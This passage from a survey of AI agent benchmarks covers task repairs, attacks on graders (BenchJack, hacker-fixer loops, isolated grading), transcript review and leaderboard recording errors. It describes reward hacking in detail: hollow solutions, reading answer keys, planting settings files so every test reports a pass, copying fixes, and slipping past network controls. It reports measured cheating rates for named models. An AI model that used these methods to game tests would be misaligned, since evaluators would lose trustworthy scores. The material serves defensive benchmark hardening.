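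The score sets no such limit on how much wrong work passed. Rajan attacked V2 and found that many of its graders still accept wrong patches. The engineers' procedure was not designed to strengthen weak tests, since they discarded nearly all the tasks that had them. Memorization could also have raised the score, because the projects and their fixes are older than the models.

### The repair of Terminal-Bench

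Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, review by models and attempts to exploit its graders before its release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. For version 2.1, released in May 2026, Buchanan and colleagues used those reports, agents' transcripts and model audits to repair 28 of the 89 tasks, and discarded none.

Sixteen of the 28 repaired tasks had instructions that disagreed with their tests, 12 depended on something that had changed since release, and eight had unsuitable environments or limits. Some tasks had more than one fault. The project's maintainers accepted each change only after a person had reviewed it. The model audit flagged 20 of the 28 repaired tasks, a recall of 71.4%, and raised another 15 flags that led to no repair, which gives a precision of 57.1%. These figures probably overstate the audit's accuracy, because the audit helped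 to produce the final list of repairs.

A few repairs had large effects. The pass rate on `polyglot-c-py`, in which one file has to work in two programming languages, rose from 5% to 80%. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change across the repaired tasks. Other repairs made tasks stricter. In `overfull-hbox`, a broken environment had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, and the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

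Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores moved by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places, but the order barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.958). The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mainly helped agents that could already do the work. After the repairs, at least one agent solved every task, according to the release note from Terminal-Bench (2026).

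The time limit remained a problem in version 2.1, where more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex software than with Terminal-Bench's own agent software, but most of that gap disappeared when both setups had up to 32 times as long. A ranking at the standard limit therefore reflects speed as well as skill. Telling agents how much time they have left may not help, because when Bercovich tried it, they began to act irrationally near the end. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which leading models rarely use up.

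### Whether to change the tests or the instruction

When a test checks for something that the instruction omits, a builder can add it to the instruction or remove it from the test. The two repair projects take opposite approaches. Dan and colleagues never change a test to fit an instruction, because a weaker test measures something different. If a test depends on how the reference solution happens to work, they discard the task. Buchanan and colleagues prefer to relax the test. They argue that listing the grader's requirements in the instruction gives away part of the answer, and that a looser test keeps the task at its intended difficulty.

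Terminal-Bench's repairs were split more evenly between tests and instructions than that argument suggests. Among the 16 tasks whose instructions and tests disagreed, the repairs changed only the tests in six, only the instructions in six, and both in four.

If a test checks a requirement that the instruction leaves out, whether to change the test or the instruction depends on whether a user would care about the requirement. A billing customer doesn't care whether a function is named `prorate`. Adding its name and inputs to the instruction would also tell the agent how to divide up the calculation, so it is better to change the test. But the customer does care which plan covers the day of the switch. The agent cannot work that out from the complaint, and the test needs an expected total, so the instruction should state the rule.

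Changing a task's tests is riskier than correcting its wording. Aggarwal and Hu found that looser tests accepted patches that missed closely related cases, and many of the stricter tests that Rajan generated rejected the human fix. Correcting the wording avoids both problems, which is a practical argument for Dan and colleagues' rule even where changing the test would be the better repair.

An instruction that follows their rule and states everything the tests check can look like a leak. The first audit treated long lists of requirements as a warning sign, since they often repeated the reference patch. The engineers disagreed with many of these flags. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks outright, and 26 of those tasks had been flagged for leakage, more than the 22 listed under that fault in the final table.

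The engineers distinguished between describing a behaviour and describing the code that produces it. One instruction, from the email program Tutanota, specified which block of code to edit around a decryption call. The engineers replaced it with a description of the error the program should report. By that standard, a long list of required behaviours is not a leak, but it may still make a task easier, since finding out what the program should do is part of a programmer's work. Running agents with and without the disputed passages would show how much they help.

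### What discarding tasks does to difficulty

Repairs tend to raise scores because they make some impossible tasks possible. Dan and colleagues followed 27 tasks with repaired instructions, including 18 that every agent setup had failed before the repair. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. The repair does not make agents more capable, so scores from before and after it are not comparable.

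Discarding an impossible task raises every agent's score, while discarding one with weak tests can lower scores by removing an easy pass. Discarding tasks can also narrow what the benchmark covers, because skills that are hard to test will be underrepresented among the tasks that remain. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests because the engineers did not write new tests for them.

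After the repairs, leading agents scored so close to 100% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 that the full set could hardly distinguish them. Dan and colleagues therefore also report results on 51 harder tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They chose tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, then dropped three after expert review.

Tasks chosen because agents fail them need careful inspection, since they are more likely to be broken. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, and another 9 are solvable but agents rarely solve them. If a builder keeps only the 19 hardest tasks, more than half of the benchmark will be broken, compared with a tenth of the original set.

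Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, built a small, difficult benchmark from 6,627 existing tasks. They kept 1,311 on which three leading models passed at most a third of their attempts. A model audited these and cut them to 307, and human reviewers then rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. After the final repairs, 82 tasks remained. The researchers also dropped tasks that became too easy once repaired, which kept the benchmark difficult but made it unrepresentative of the original collection. The best agent they tested solved 28.0% of the benchmark.

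Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed two tasks because all the latest models solved them every time, and six others for reasons such as solutions having been published or models refusing to attempt them. Removing tasks that every agent solves lowers scores even if the agents stay the same. The benchmark's maintainers use version numbers to tell users whether they can keep their old results. If the first number changes, the tasks or the environment have changed, and users have to run their agents again. If the second changes, they can regrade old runs with the new grader. If only the third changes, old results are still valid.

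## Attacking the grader to find its weaknesses

Reference solutions, idle agents and ordinary pilot runs show how a grader treats honest work or no work, but not what happens when an agent attacks the grader. Many harnesses are easy to attack because they run the tests in the environment where the agent worked, or accept a result that the agent could have changed. An agent can then pass because it influenced the grading rather than because it solved the task.

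In the invented billing task, the harness runs the hidden tests and reads a report of which ones passed. Some testing programs automatically load settings files from the project under test, and the agent's patch can add such a file. If that file alters the report, every test can appear to pass while the customer still pays $90.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that SWE-bench had this fault. The harness restored the hidden tests' files but kept any other file the agent had added, so one short file was enough to pass almost every task.

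### BenchJack

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying design faults into eight classes. Most of these remedies come from their checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark builders.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share files or a running program | Grade outside the agent's environment |
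| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the answer key | Keep keys out of the agent's files and off public sites |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs the agent's text as a program | Treat the text as data and check its format |
| Instructions to a judging model | The agent's answer tells the judge how to rule | Mark off the answer, and add checks by fixed rules |
| Weak text matching | A long reply contains the right phrase by chance | Require close matches for short answers |
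| Gaps in the scoring logic | A crash or skipped check does not count as a failure | Send every task through the full scoring process |
| Trust in the agent's output | The grader accepts a log or score that the agent could have written | Work out the result independently |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not need | Remove them |

These flaws often combine. Unnecessary permissions may be harmless alone, but they can let an attacker use a small fault in the grader to take control of the whole machine.

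BenchJack, the group's automated auditor, gives a coding agent a procedure with three stages:

1. **Map the evaluation.** The agent finds the scoring code and the task files, and traces every point at which something under an agent's control reaches the grader.
2. **Scan for flaws.** It goes through the eight classes and records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
3. **Build a demonstration.** It writes an attack and refines it until it passes as many tasks as possible without solving them. The attack has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

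Demonstrating an attack on the grader saves reviewers a lot of work. Confirming a suspected flaw takes time, but anyone can see that something is wrong when an agent scores 100% without solving a task.

Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks in May 2026. It found 219 flaws and produced near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary so much that the attack worked on only part of the set. Most of the flaws affected either one task or an entire benchmark. Because a single benchmark-wide flaw can be enough for a near-perfect score, the number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) advises builders to find out whether a weakness belongs to one task or to the harness, since a weak harness affects every task built on it.

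The same group had published a blog post in April 2026 about attacks on eight benchmarks, and its results are easy to confuse with those of the May paper. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the April attacks scored 100% or nearly 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld. The May paper does not include GAIA, and its attack on OSWorld passed more than 90% of the tasks.

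Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable because their graders shared an environment with the agent, and no small change to the code could separate the two. On the four benchmarks with better designs, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero.

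### How many terminal tasks models can hack

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, looked for weaknesses in individual tasks. They gave three models the instructions for 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models could not see the graders' code. A judging model removed the runs in which a model had solved the task, and the researchers found no errors when they checked the first 49 tasks by hand. By their count, the models hacked 323 tasks, or 16%.

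That total of 1,968 includes 108 duplicates, because the benchmarks overlap. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which describes the published collection of attacks, reports 331 hackable tasks out of 1,860. A follow-up study in October counts the same 3,632 successful attacks but lists 409 hackable tasks (22%). All the added tasks come from Terminal-Bench and related benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the count rises from 13 to 47 of the 89 tasks, so these figures are best treated as rough.

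Most of the attacks did not tamper with the grader. About 62% used a hollow solution, which passes the tests without any real logic. In one task, the agent had to write a script that monitors disk health. Its script ignored the diagnostic data and reported a disk as healthy or failing based on words in the file's name. About 15% of the attacks read the grader's code or answers, and 12% replaced or altered a system program. An attack could fall into more than one category.

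### The hacker-fixer loop

A grader that rejects everything is impossible to hack, so a falling attack rate does not prove that a repair is good. Zhong and colleagues' *hacker-fixer loop* therefore uses three models, one to attack the grader, one to repair it and one to solve the task honestly:

1. The solver attempts the original task up to four times. If it never passes, the researchers leave the task out.
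2. The hacker tries to pass without doing the work. It has three attempts, and the loop ends if all three fail.
3. The fixer studies a successful attack and changes the grader to reject it. If it decides that the hacker really solved the task, it changes nothing.
4. The solver attempts the task again. If it passes, the repair stays. Otherwise the harness undoes the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.
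5. The loop returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds.

In the main version, the hacker can read the grader's code, which lets a weaker model find faults that a stronger one might find without the code. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired graders against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, the stronger model's success rate fell from 76% to zero.

The KernelBench experiment also shows why the solver is necessary. To save time, the researchers had replaced it with the reference solution, which does not use the standard method of loading custom code that the instructions recommend. The reference solution therefore still passed after the repairs blocked that method, but the final grader rejected every honest solution in the evaluation. After the researchers had a model relax two of the restrictions, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest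 attempts and still rejected all the attacks.

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, a model acted as solver, though a single solver attempt is a limited check. After the repairs, attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%, and its honest pass rate also fell, from 76% to 65%.

This method can't fix some tasks. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The builder would have to redesign the environment to distinguish the two.

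### The October follow-up

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) changed the order of work by moving each grader into a separate environment before running the loop for up to 15 rounds. A repair now had to pass three checks: a model reviewed the change, the new grader had to accept a collection of earlier honest solutions, and a solver had to complete the task from scratch.

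GPT-5.6 Luna made the repairs, and stronger models tested them. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| State of the grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without the grader's code | Attacks with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separated from the agent | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

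When Opus 5 could not see the grader's code, the attack rate fell by 58 points, and separation accounts for about 40 of them. Separation helped much less when the model could read the code, because the model could then write an output that met the tests' exact conditions. Many public benchmarks publish their graders, so an agent may have seen the code during training or find it online. For those benchmarks, 12.1% could be too optimistic.

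The 12.1% also refers to single attempts. With three attempts per task, Opus 5 hacked 17.6% of the tasks at least once without the code and 71.6% with it.

The three checks kept the repairs from becoming too strict. Without them, Opus 5's honest pass rate fell to 71.2%. In one image-classification task, a repair limited which files the harness copied to the grader. All 11 saved solutions still passed, but a new solver split its program into two files, and the harness did not copy one of them. The fixer added the missing file to the list of files to copy and kept the rest of the repair.

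The model fees were about $1.45 per task, not counting some of the judging and review. Terminal-Bench has adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit its tasks.

### Grading in a fresh environment

The harness separates the grader from the agent by stopping the agent and copying its work into a new environment. The tests, software and settings there come from the benchmark's trusted copy. Copying fewer files gives the agent fewer ways to influence the result.

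*AutoformBench* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, takes only one file and one folder from the agent. Everything else comes from a trusted copy, including the statements the agent had to prove and the list of permitted axioms. The grader confirms that the agent has proved the original statements, and a second, independent proof checker rechecks the accepted proofs.

In most software tasks, the grader has to run the agent's code, so the code can interfere with grading even in a fresh environment. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that SWE-bench applies each patch in a new container but reads the result from a log that the patched code can write to. DeepSWE also grades in a separate environment, but any extra files in the agent's patch are present when the tests run.

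In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) also found weaknesses by attacking the graders of their benchmark, in which agents keep extending their own programs. They graded a copy of the agent's work in a separate container, but in one early version a background process left by the submitted program could change the score. In another, a function saved its answers to repeated inputs, which made it appear 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They now run submitted code under an account that can neither read the answers nor write the score, and they vary the inputs on every timed run.

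SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues' own system, also separates running the code from judging its output. In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that it can select every second letter of a word. A trusted program outside the test environment sends "abcdef", receives an output and compares it with "ace". The expected answer and the comparison both stay outside the environment where the agent's code runs, so the code cannot read the answer there or mark itself as passing. Each test, or group of related tests, runs in a new environment, which prevents one test from affecting the next.

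Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, at a median cost of about $10 each. Coding agents devised 429 attacks while converting the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none, but a conversion wasn't finished until it rejected those attacks. In a fairer test with new attacks, agents could read all the grading code but not the expected answers, and SplitBench rejected 75% of their attempts. Most of the remaining attempts succeeded because the original tests were weak.

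SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of the agents' attempts. That is good evidence that the conversion changed little, but it also means SplitBench makes most of the same mistakes as the original graders. Separating the agent from the grader cannot correct a test that checks too little, or show whether the agent copied a working solution from the web.

The trusted part can have faults too. In one conversion, the judging program reserved memory based on a number supplied by the submission, so a huge number could have crashed the machine. Network access also remains a risk when the agent needs an outside service. In the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, agents got past the network controls through a package service they were allowed to use.

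### Possible and actual inflation

The main objection to these audits is that ordinary evaluations don't ask agents to cheat. A successful attack shows how much a score could be inflated, but doesn't measure how much it was inflated in an ordinary run. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and an attack could pass all 100, so the possible inflation is 40 points. If the agent's ordinary run passes only two of the other 40 tasks, both by exploiting the grader, the actual inflation is two points. Subtracting the possible inflation from a published score could therefore seriously understate how many tasks the agent solved.

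In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had models review 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks for evidence that agents had actually used shortcuts. They counted a violation only when the transcript showed that the agent had deliberately used a shortcut relevant to its grade. The results for Terminal-Bench vary greatly with the question asked.

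| Question | Terminal-Bench version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attack built for the benchmark pass without solving the tasks? | 2.0 | Yes, on nearly all 89 tasks |
| Can models hack a task when told to, without seeing the grader's code? | 2.0 | Yes, on 13 or 47 of 89 tasks, depending on the count |
| Did ordinary passing runs include a violation? | 2.1 | On 1.3% of the compared tasks for GPT-5.5 and 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

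Even the last row does not measure how much scores are inflated, because the agent may not have needed the shortcut, as with copied fixes. Most violations also do not involve an attack on the grader. Luo and colleagues found that many came from fixes left in Git history. The most common loophole in submissions to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard was finding solutions online, according to its *leaderboard integrity update*.

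Researchers should therefore report possible and actual score inflation separately, and give context for how often agents used an exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that researchers state what they counted, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they did and how they identified exploits. It also recommends checking whether the behaviour continues after closing the loophole.

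Defenders of these audits reply that agents exploit weaknesses more as they become more capable, so a flaw that no agent exploits today may distort scores later. On SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found violations on 24% of the compared tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for Claude Fable 5. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The rate fell in the newest models, to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the fall comes from the method, which counts only tasks that a model passed. If a model stops cheating on a task and fails it, the task drops out of the count. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%. The models' harnesses and network access also differed, so neither the earlier rise nor the fall can be attributed to the models alone.

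How often agents exploit a weakness also depends on the opportunity. Luo and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but only 0.7% on another set called HCAST, possibly because agents could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven models took them in 20.8% to 76.1% of cases. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. These rates can't be applied to ordinary benchmarks because the researchers planted the shortcuts, but they show that agents can cheat without being told to.

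The reply is a good reason to repair weaknesses before agents use them, especially at a cost of a few dollars per task, but it doesn't justify marking down scores agents have already earned. The low rates for the newest models don't make a weak grader safe to keep, because builders cannot know whether the next model will behave the same way.

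## Checking completed runs and reported scores

A builder cannot foresee every route a new model will find, so some faults can be found only by examining the completed runs. A recorded pass or fail doesn't show how the agent got it, or even whether the grader ran. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which transcripts showed that a score was misleading. Some agents had found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs. METR also found a scoring bug that had made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on HCAST 16% too low.

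Transcripts also reveal failures unrelated to ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tools. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) report that one model used the answer-submission tool to refuse about 30% of its tasks. If a grader counts refusals as failures, a model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as one that is unable to do it.

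### Reviewing transcripts

In 2025 CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used language models to search its own past evaluations for cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges in which the agent has to recover a secret string, GPT-5 passed three times and o3 once with help from the web. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 twice used a later version of the code, and o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks or writing code to suit the tests. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server hang. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader accepted the result.

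Staff confirmed each successful case by hand, though the search may have missed others. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI counted eight instances of o4-mini editing test files, but the edits had no effect because the harness restores those files before grading.

CAISI has published advice based on this work, and Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give a longer procedure. Applied to the question of how agents obtained their passes, the advice comes to this:

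1. Choose the runs. A random sample shows how common a problem is, but rare cheating is easier to find among suspicious runs, such as passes after very few steps, or hard tasks solved by an agent that fails easy ones.
2. Write down which routes are prohibited, with examples of what does and doesn't count. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt banned looking up any further details of the flaw, although staff thought it reasonable to download the program's source code. The new prompt allows the source code and bans published analyses and attacks.
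3. Give a reviewing model the transcript, the rules and the intended solution. Make it cite the messages that support its verdict, because reviewing models sometimes report things that aren't there.
4. Have people label a sample without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample should include runs that the model cleared.
5. Report how often the model was wrong, as well as how much cheating it found.

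Evaluators differ on whether to show the reviewer the grade. Cursor's auditing model did not see it, which prevents a reviewer from searching passing runs harder than failing ones. CAISI's reviewing models had trouble determining whether the agent had succeeded, so staff started telling them the outcome. An evaluator can avoid this conflict by asking the reviewer only whether the agent used a prohibited route, then having a program combine the answer with the grade.

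The wording of the question matters too. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested office and customer-service agents with yes-or-no criteria for each task. They preferred "No API keys were disclosed in any email" to a criterion about "sensitive information", because a judge has less to interpret. (An API key is a password that one program uses to access another.)

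For the fourth step, suppose a reviewing model flags 50 of 500 transcripts, and people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones. Each flagged transcript in the sample represents two, and each unflagged one represents 18. If people find one violation among the 25 unflagged transcripts, the best estimate is that the model missed 18 in all, none of which people would find by checking only flagged transcripts.

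### How often reviewing models are wrong

Mohl and colleagues measured these errors in transcripts from coding, research, customer-service and security benchmarks. They used two models to look for four kinds of fault, and people labelled a sample of the results.

| Fault | GPT-5.4: faults caught | GPT-5.4: sound runs cleared | Sonnet 4.6: faults caught | Sonnet 4.6: sound runs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
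| Access to the answer | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |
| Task open to guessing | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Tool failure | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |

Even a grader with the better-looking figures raises many false alarms when faults are rare. In the first row, the published figures imply that about 13% of transcripts had the fault. GPT-5.4 would flag about 23%, and only four in ten of those flags would be right. The correction for grading errors also works here. With *r* = 0.30 and *w* = 0.16, a flag rate of 0.23 gives (0.23 − 0.16) / 0.54, or about 0.13.

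Many errors came from missing context. Both models flagged nearly all the CVE-Bench runs because the agents looked for hidden information, which is part of a hacking task. They also reported missing software as a fault in CORE-Bench, where installing it is part of the task. But they also found real problems that people could easily overlook. One CORE-Bench task asked for the labels on a chart, and the agent read them in the plotting code without running the analysis.

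The people who labelled the test transcripts could see the models' verdicts, contrary to Dubois and colleagues' advice, so the true agreement between people and models may be lower. People also miss things in long transcripts. Mohl and colleagues assume that a person catches 80% of violations. At that rate, finding no violations in 75 transcripts is enough to rule out a violation rate above 5% with about 95% confidence (0.96 to the power of 75 is 0.047). A model that catches half of violations would have to find none in 120 transcripts. Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes far more work because it requires about 100 confirmed violations, and if one transcript in ten has a violation, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

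Judging models do worse on some other questions. Rajan found that when a model was asked whether new tests blocked an exploit, it was wrong in 38% of the cases that could be settled by running the tests. Advani and colleagues studied agents that falsely claim success, and no judging setup scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, according to Sediqin and colleagues. Transcript review is also becoming harder, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

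### Writing new tests for each pass

A transcript can show that an agent copied a fix, but it is weaker evidence of whether the agent's own code is correct. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the code by writing new tests for each passing patch. *UTBoost* and *SWE-ABS* strengthened each task's tests once, without targeting a particular patch.

TestJack's auditing model sets up three copies of the project, one with the agent's patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither. It splits the instruction into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It then searches the patch for weak points, such as code that the tests never run, and writes a test for each suspected fault. In one DeepSWE task, the official test checked that some compressed data was smaller than another file. The agent's patch cut off the end of the data when it was too long,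 and a test that decompresses the result reveals the fault.

Yao and colleagues guard against bad tests in three ways:

- The reference solution has to pass the new test, which removes many tests with wrong expectations.
- A second model compares the test with the instruction, without using the reference solution as a guide, and rejects it if it demands something the instruction doesn't require.
- If the instruction only implies a requirement, and more than half of the models miss it in most of their passing runs, Yao and colleagues blame the instruction and let the pass stand.

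The third rule can excuse real mistakes, because most models may omit something that a careful programmer would include. The first rule works only if the human fix used as the reference solution is complete. If that fix lacks a required behaviour, it fails a fair test of that behaviour, and TestJack discards the test.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Share refuted | Score before and after |
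|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

DeepSWE accounted for 80% of the refuted passes, so the overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark. The high rate is surprising because DeepSWE's builders wrote their tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. But its tasks are longer than ordinary bug fixes, so an auditor has more requirements to check and more chances to find a fault.

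Rajan's much lower figure for DeepSWE, 0.9% of passes, came from a stricter rule. TestJack also counts violations of implied requirements, and only one model reviews each new test. A model made the final judgement in both audits. Most of the refuted patches probably have some defect, since each fails a test that the reference solution passes. It is much less clear how many of those defects would matter to a user.

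TestJack examines only passing runs, so it can lower a score but can't raise one when a correct patch has failed an unfair test.

Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, which audits a few runs per task and applies the resulting tests to all the others. On three benchmarks, it refuted 72.4% of the passes that the full audit had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. But it refuted 1,863 passes in total, only about half of which the full audit had also refuted. If a test is based on a doubtful reading of the instruction, sharing it repeats the mistake across every run of the task instead of limiting the harm to one run.

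### Runs that the grader never saw

All these audits rely on the harness having graded every run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a case in which it didn't. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and Generalist, which is general-purpose. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower, which suggests that a general design substantially reduces accuracy.

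τ-bench calls its grader only when a conversation formally ends. That happens if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist usually sent a closing message and exited, and no stop signal followed. The harness then stored the run as a failure without comparing the databases. It had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

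Liu replayed the agents' saved actions and applied τ-bench's own grading rule to every run. Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, level with Tool-Calling's. Generalist still trailed Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but mostly by a few points. Among the two scaffolds' 27 runs, 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings reversed.

Most of the gain came from tasks in which the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that did nothing would also have passed them. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%, and the added passes were cases in which the agent had made the required change but got no credit for it. The comparison is fairer now that both scaffolds face the same rule, but neither score is much evidence of how well an agent handles customer service.

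Liu found three other errors in the records of this leaderboard and of τ²-bench. None caused an error message or an implausible number.

**Cost.** The leaderboard's software logged some model calls twice, once for an outer program and once for the inner program that made the call. Adding up every log entry therefore gave double the true cost for 70 of 134 runs and the correct cost for 46. One run appeared to cost $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. Because the error varied between runs, it also changed which agents looked like good value.

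When τ-bench's grader runs the reference solution, the environment adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found these added steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. Fifty-eight records contained the complete reference solution even though the agent had used no tools. A transcript reviewer who relied on the list of actions would be judging steps the grader ran.

Benchmark maintainers sometimes run a new grader on old transcripts to keep results comparable. An announced correction to τ²-bench's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 airline tasks changed the results of 77 of 800 runs, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. On the telecom tasks, the regrading program failed to recognise the format of four files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points.

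Liu's checks for these faults need little code:

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Ungraded runs | Publish the share of runs that reached the grader |
| Double-counted costs | Count each model response once, and show how far the old total exceeds the new one |
| The grader's actions in the agent's record | Label every action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's |
| Changes caused by regrading | Name the grader version, publish scores before and after, and stop if too many replayed steps fail |

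Liu also recommends putting a list of known errors inside each archive, because people who have already downloaded the data won't see a notice on a website. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced all three of its errors and posted notices within five weeks, but the archived numbers stayed the same. By early November 2026, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports.

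Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are, though the conditions that lead to them are widespread. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a search of another harness and its surrounding code for places that handle errors. Of the 76 places found, eight could hide a failed run or record the wrong reason why it ended. One of the eight needed a fix, and other safeguards covered most of the rest.

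### Four checks on a recorded pass

Sediqin and colleagues combine several of these ideas in what they call a trust layer, which leaves the recorded score alone and adds a verdict on whether to believe it. A pass has to meet four conditions:

1. The benchmark's grader, run again on the saved output, confirms the pass.
2. The answer can be traced to commands the agent ran or files it read. A correct number that the agent typed without computing it fails, unless the task allows a direct answer.
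3. The agent's final message contains no serious false claim about the result.
4. Five runs of the task all give the same result (pass, partial or fail).

Every decision follows fixed rules. Models label some of the evidence, and each label needs a majority of three votes. The researchers applied the method to Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and to Terminal-Bench 4.0, with five agent configurations on each. The table shows the combined results, and a single pass can fail more than one check.

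| Outcome | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader did not confirm the pass | 34 | 24 |
| Answer not traced to any work | 31 | 19 |
| Serious false claim | 7 | 12 |
| Result varied over five runs | 20 | 68 |
| Met all four conditions | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The low totals do not mean that most passes were fraudulent. An agent that solves a task nine times in ten will pass all five runs only 59% of the time, so a capable agent that does not cheat will often fail the fourth check. That check is also noisy. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs in two separate campaigns, its results varied on 25% of tasks in one and 46% in the other, although the second used a random subset of the same tasks. The first check is also strict, because it rejects a pass if the grader cannot run offline.

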